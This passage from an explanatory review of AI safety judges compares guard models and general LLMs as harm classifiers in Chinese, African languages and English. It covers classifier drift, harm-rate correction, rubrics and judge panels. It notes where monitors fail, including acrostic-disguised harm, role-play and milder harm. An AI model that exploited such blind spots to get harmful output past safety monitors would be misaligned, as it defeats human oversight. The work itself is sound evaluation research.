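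More capable general models weren't better at catching disguised harm. In five of six comparisons between related models, the newer or larger one flagged fewer harmless requests, but in three of those five it also missed more harmful ones. For instance, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of harmless requests and caught 86.4% of harmful ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% and caught 90.5%. So even when a team has good reason to prefer a general model, the strongest one available isn't necessarily the best judge.

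### Guard models on Chinese responses

*Who Judges the Judges?* reports much worse results for guard models than *BELLS-O* does. It tested seven of them on about 35,000 responses to Chinese requests disguised in 21 ways. The table lists Qwen3Guard twice because its results depend on how a team counts its middle label.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% |
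| Qwen3Guard, middle label counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 50.3% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle label counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% |

No guard model was best on every measure. WildGuard raised the fewest false alarms but missed more than three-quarters of the harmful responses, while the judges with the highest recall flagged several times as many safe responses as WildGuard did. When the harmful message was hidden in the first characters of successive lines, the best of the seven judges caught only about a quarter of the harmful responses.

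Guard models score much higher than this on standard tests. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a new guard model, WildGuard had an average F1 score of 0.85 and Qwen3Guard 0.83. On the Chinese responses, WildGuard's F1 score was 0.34 and Qwen3Guard's was 0.53 or 0.55. Harmful responses were less common in the Chinese test, which lowers precision and therefore F1, but this can't explain the low recall. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, all fine-tuned classifiers, also did badly, on responses that were unusually difficult to judge.

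PolyGuard's results suggest one reason for the difference. It flagged safe Chinese responses more often than unsafe ones, and on three kinds of role-play it flagged at least 98.7% of the safe responses. In *BELLS-O*, it flagged 0.3% of safe responses. Those responses came with harmless requests, while nearly all the requests in the Chinese test were risky. PolyGuard may therefore have been judging the requests rather than the responses, although a similar pattern could appear if the researchers misread its output.

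The Chinese test can't show whether frontier models would have done better, because they helped set the correct answers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled each response, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed those on which they disagreed. Three experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits. For most responses, a guard model was therefore scored on whether it agreed with frontier models, and some of its apparent errors could be the frontier models' mistakes.

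### African languages

*AfriGuard* directly compares small fine-tuned classifiers with frontier models. Three native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on almost 99% of requests. The test covers only requests, in ten African languages and in English translation.

Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 0.53 or lower in the African languages, where guessing would give about 0.5. Most commercial general-purpose models did well, although DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 15 points lower than in English. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, scored 0.91, while ShieldGemma 9B scored 0.53. The two models are about the same size, so the gap probably comes from AfriqueQwen's extra training in African languages.

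Weak guard models can fail in opposite ways in languages they handle poorly. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the others tended to flag too much. A team that tests one guard model in Hausa or Zulu therefore can't assume that another will make the same mistakes.

The 270-million-parameter classifier did much better for its size after training on the researchers' own data. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger. But the larger guard model in their chart is ShieldGemma 9B, which does little better than guessing, so matching it shows little. The small classifier also had an advantage similar to that of HarmBench's classifier in Gao's test, because the same process produced its training data and the test. The test scenarios were new to it, but Grok 3 had written the requests in both.

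### Learning to refuse and learning to judge

The researchers also fine-tuned general models on ordinary conversations in which the assistant refused every unsafe request and helped with every safe one. They then tested whether the models had got better at labelling requests. This kind of test is more direct because it changes a single model's behaviour.

| Tiny Aya Earth in African languages | Before | After |
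|---|---|---|
| Safety of its responses, scored by GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3 | 68.7 |
| F1 score for labelling requests | 0.755 | 0.868 |

Tiny Aya Earth became safer and judged requests more accurately, even though its training included no safety verdicts. A version trained to state whether a request was safe before responding had almost the same F1 score (0.864). So the model learned to judge requests about as well from examples of good behaviour as from explicit labels.

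This is some of the strongest evidence for a link. Unlike the SDGO experiments, it included safe requests, so the model can't have improved just by flagging more. But the training rewarded selective refusal, which itself teaches a model to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Training a model to refuse more of everything would probably not have the same effect. The model may also have improved because it learned more of the languages. Nobody tested whether it had become better at judging responses.

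Results for a second model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, were less clear. After the same training, it improved mainly in English, where its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.82. A score of 0.42 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the original model had trouble with the task's format. The fine-tuned model was also worse than the original at naming the type of harm.

### How long a classifier stays accurate

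Developers train a guard model on responses from the chatbots available at the time, and later chatbots may write differently. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on pairs of responses from older, weaker models, where both responses in a pair came from the same model and the judge had to pick the correct one. They then tested the judges on pairs from newer, stronger models.

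On maths problems, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of base model and training method. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, so the fall alone doesn't prove that outdated training data caused it. Singh and colleagues therefore trained other judges on the newer responses. These judges did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test, so outdated training data accounts for at least part of the fall.

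Judges trained on newer responses generalized fairly well to older ones. Their accuracy on the older responses was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on older responses. All the judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the responses came from models that were.

The study covers maths and general knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about harm. The effect could be smaller for safety, since blatantly dangerous instructions probably look much the same whichever model wrote them. It could also be larger, because safer models tend to produce milder and less obvious harm, which a classifier trained on blatant examples may never have seen. WildGuard, released in 2024, missed most of the harmful Chinese responses from newer models, but the language and the disguises could explain that even if the classifier's age had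 no effect.

A change of policy causes a similar problem, because fine-tuning also fixes the definition of harm. Nemotron Safety Guard did badly under the ball-sports policy that Alloula and colleagues wrote, yet it changed its verdicts more readily than any other judge when given extra information about a request. A guard model can therefore respond to new facts and still apply an old definition of harm. A general model may also fail to apply a new policy, but a team can try a different prompt before it has to collect new labels and retrain the model.

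## How should a safety judge be chosen and its errors corrected?

A team should choose a judge by the mistakes it makes on a human-labelled sample of the answers it will grade. Neither the candidate's own safety record nor its score on a public benchmark can replace that test. The team can also use the sample to correct the judge's reported harm rate, provided the judge is reasonably accurate and keeps making mistakes at about the same rate.

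### Testing candidates on the answers to be graded

Suppose the team with the 50,000 customer-service answers tries a judge that flags 5,500 of them. People must label some flagged answers and some passed ones, because labels on flagged answers alone give the judge's precision but not its recall. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 55 flagged answers. The team can instead label 200 flagged and 300 passed answers, then scale the results for each group up to its full size. The counts are invented.

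| | All answers | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,500 | 200 | 118 (59%) | 3,245 |
| Passed | 44,500 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 1,780 |
| Total | 50,000 | 500 | 130 | 5,025 |

About 10% of the answers are harmful. The judge's recall is 65% (3,245 of 5,025) and its false positive rate is 5% (2,255 of 44,975). A team that forgot to scale up the sample counts would calculate a recall of 91% (118 of 130), which is far too high. Other candidate judges can grade the same 500 answers, with the same scaling.

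The best judge may depend on the kind of harm. In tests by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, Mistral Large agreed with people on 73% of the sexually explicit pairs and Llama 3 70B on 59%. On child sexual abuse, Llama led 78% to 69%. A judge's accuracy can vary just as much between languages, as GPT-4o's poor results in Arabic showed.

Separate figures for each category or language require many labels, however. Measuring a recall of 65% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 harmful answers. If 10% of answers are harmful, finding that many means labelling about 900 random answers for each category or language, so most teams can do this only for the few that matter most.

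The team should also count how often the judge refuses to give a verdict, separately for harmful and harmless answers. A refusal only adds review time if people will check everything the judge declines, but if nobody will, a refusal on a harmful answer is a miss.

The team can compare candidate judges on one number by subtracting each judge's false positive rate from its recall. The result, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites an argument by Collot and colleagues that J is the right measure for choosing judges because it doesn't depend on how common the trait being judged is. J gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not suit a team that fears missed harm more than false alarms.

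### How errors change the reported rate

The next table shows how two judges would label 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. Their recall figures are roughly those of Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen2.5 3B in Gao's test, but their false positive rates are invented.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 65 | 6 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 45 | 9 |
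| Reported harm rate | 11% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The two judges have almost the same accuracy, yet Judge B makes the chatbot look about seven times safer than Judge A does.

Judge A's figure is close to the truth only because its 45 false flags nearly cancel its 35 misses. If 2% of the answers were harmful, Judge A would report 6.2%, and if 30% were, it would report 23%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that any imperfect judge whose verdicts beat chance overstates low rates and understates high ones. For Judge A, the dividing line is 12.5%. A very safe chatbot will therefore usually look worse than it is, unless the judge makes almost no false flags.

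### The correction

The reported rate combines correct flags with false ones:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For Judge A, the corrected rate is (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.10, which matches the true 10%. Lee and colleagues credit the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

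The formula becomes useful next month, when the team wants a new estimate of the share of harmful answers without labelling another 500. The team doesn't need it for the batch its sample came from, because the labels already show that about 10% of those answers are harmful.

That figure will be uncertain because the error rates are only estimates. If the team had measured Judge A on 50 harmful and 450 harmless answers, Lee and colleagues' method for calculating the margin of error would put the true rate between about 6% and 14%. Labelling 500 of the new answers at random instead would give a narrower range, about 7% to 13%. But for a judge with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01, the corrected range would be about 9% to 11%. So the correction saves labelling only if the judge is already good.

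*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For Judge A, that gives 11% × 59% = 6.5%, which counts the harm the judge caught but not the 3.5% it missed. For Judge B, it gives 0.6%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 1.5%. The researchers had human labels only for responses a judge had flagged, so they couldn't measure missed harm.

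Multiplying the number of reported successes by the judge's precision shows how many are real. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction. But the ranking could change again if the judge missed more harm from some attacks than from others. Precision also changes with the harm rate, so a team can't safely reuse an earlier figure.

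### When the correction breaks down

The formula becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate. With exact error rates, it recovers the true rate of 10% even from Judge B's measured 1.5%, because 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.10. But if the team estimated Judge B's false positive rate at 0.5% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 18%, and at 1.4% it would be 2%. Telling these false positive rates apart would take well over 1,000 labelled harmless answers. The method also assumes that recall is higher than the false positive rate, which wasn't true of PolyGuard on Chinese responses.

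If the reported rate is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. A corrected rate of zero means the true rate is too low for this judge to measure, and there may still be some harm.

A reported rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge's recall was about 0.2, and it found no problems in one batch. The paper argues that such a result can't put any limit on the true rate without human labels. That is a little too strong, because if the recall of 0.2 also held for the new batch, zero flags in 1,000 items would put the true rate below about 1.5%. But the team would also see zero flags if the batch contained a kind of problem that the judge always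 misses, and only human labels can rule that out.

The most serious problem for safety rankings is that a judge's error rates can differ between chatbots. Suppose 10% of one chatbot's answers are harmful, and Judge A catches 65% of them. A second chatbot gives harmful answers 12% of the time, but they are milder and Judge A catches only 45%. If Judge A also wrongly flags 5% of each chatbot's harmless answers, the reported harm rates are 11% and 9.8%, so the second chatbot looks safer. If the team corrects both rates using Judge A's error rates on the first chatbot, it gets 10% and 8%, which keeps the wrong ranking and widens the gap.

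Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, where two judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, error rates measured on a single model produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The size of the effect may not carry over from exam questions to harm, but there is good reason to expect the same problem because safer models tend to produce milder harm, which is harder to detect. A team that wants to rank chatbots should therefore label a sample of answers from each one.

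### Changing the instructions

A team can try different instructions before replacing a weak judge. Guan, Chen and Pan tested three rubrics (written grading rules) with one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026). One of the researchers had labelled 624 responses without seeing the automated verdicts and judged 366 of them harmful. The table's last column is calculated from the published error counts.

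| Rubric | Accuracy | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Rate it would report if 10% were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rubric based on StrongREJECT | 90.5% | 29 of 258 | 30 of 366 | 19% |
| Second version | 96.0% | 24 of 258 | 1 of 366 | 18% |
| Final version | 98.6% | 6 of 258 | 3 of 366 | 12% |

New instructions cut the same judge model's mistakes from 59 to 9. The results under the old instructions also show why a team should check more than the overall rate. The judge flagged 365 responses as harmful, close to the true count of 366, but 29 of those flags were wrong and it missed 30 harmful responses. These errors nearly canceled out in the overall rate, but they would no longer do so on a safer chatbot.

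The final rubric counts a response as harmful only if it contains information that someone could use. It also has rules for specific difficult cases. Usable instructions still count as harmful when they come with a disclaimer, and a role-play that only repeats the harmful request counts as harmless.

The judge may score lower than 98.6% on other material. The rubric names the style of role-play attack that produced some of the test responses, so the researchers may have written it with those responses in mind. All 624 responses came from models before the safety methods under study had changed them, and the judge's error rates could be different on responses from the changed models. No rubric is best in every test. GPT-4o with StrongREJECT's rubric scored highest among the prompted judges in the test by Yang and colleagues, but a rubric based on StrongREJECT's came last here.

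### Using a panel of judges

A team can also combine several judges and take the majority verdict. This removes a mistake only if most of the panel avoids it. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers:

- If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on about 3%.
- If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 10%.
- If they go wrong together on 6% of answers and independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on about 6.5%.

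In the last case, adding more judges with the same blind spots would never bring the error rate below 6%. The labelled sample shows how often the judges make the same mistakes. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of answers and both wrong on the same 7%, the second adds little.

Judges from different developers can still make many of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges that were right on 51–59% of the full dataset were right on only 17–30% of the responses that the other three judges had all got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

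Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels of models, which they call juries. The panel of five larger models agreed with people on 71% of pairs, and the panels of five smaller models and three selected models each agreed on 70%. The best single judge also reached 71%, and the average judge about 67%. No panel beat the best judge, but all three beat the average, so a panel would help a team that doesn't know which judge is best.

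The three selected models gained more resistance to superficial wording, because the researchers had chosen members with opposite biases. Llama 3 70B favoured whichever response came first, and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second about as strongly. Command R Plus was the third member, chosen partly because it was the least sensitive to wording. The panel was much less sensitive than most single judges. Apologies still affected it, which is unsurprising because Llama and Claude both favoured apologetic responses and could outvote Command R Plus.

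Two judges can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, but their disagreement can show that a result depends on the choice of judge. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B graded responses from 21 models. They put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of needless refusals at 8.61% and 8.71%, but its rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%. A difference of one percentage point in the judges' false positive rates could explain this entire tenfold gap. The judges disagreed mostly about indirect help and responses with partial disclaimers, so a clearer rubric might have narrowed the gap.

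A panel can also disagree so much that its majority means little. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested a patch meant to restore safety in fine-tuned models. Three judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters graded 275,966 items and were unanimous on 22.4%, slightly less often than three fair coins would all land the same way (25%). The comparison is rough because some items had more than two possible labels, so all three judges could differ, as the published agreement rates imply they did on about 6% of items.

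For some groups of models, the patch appeared to improve safety according to a majority vote of the judges but to reduce it according to a single judge, or the reverse. Han and Takahashi prefer the majority vote for this reason, but they had no human labels to show it was more accurate. In some of their examples, the majority labelled a response as a refusal even though it began by describing an attack. Two small models can also outvote a larger and possibly better one.

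A team that uses a panel can treat the majority verdict as a single judge's, measure the panel's recall and false positive rate on the labelled sample, and correct its reported rate with the same formula. If the panel does no better on that sample than its best member, the team can save money by using that member alone.
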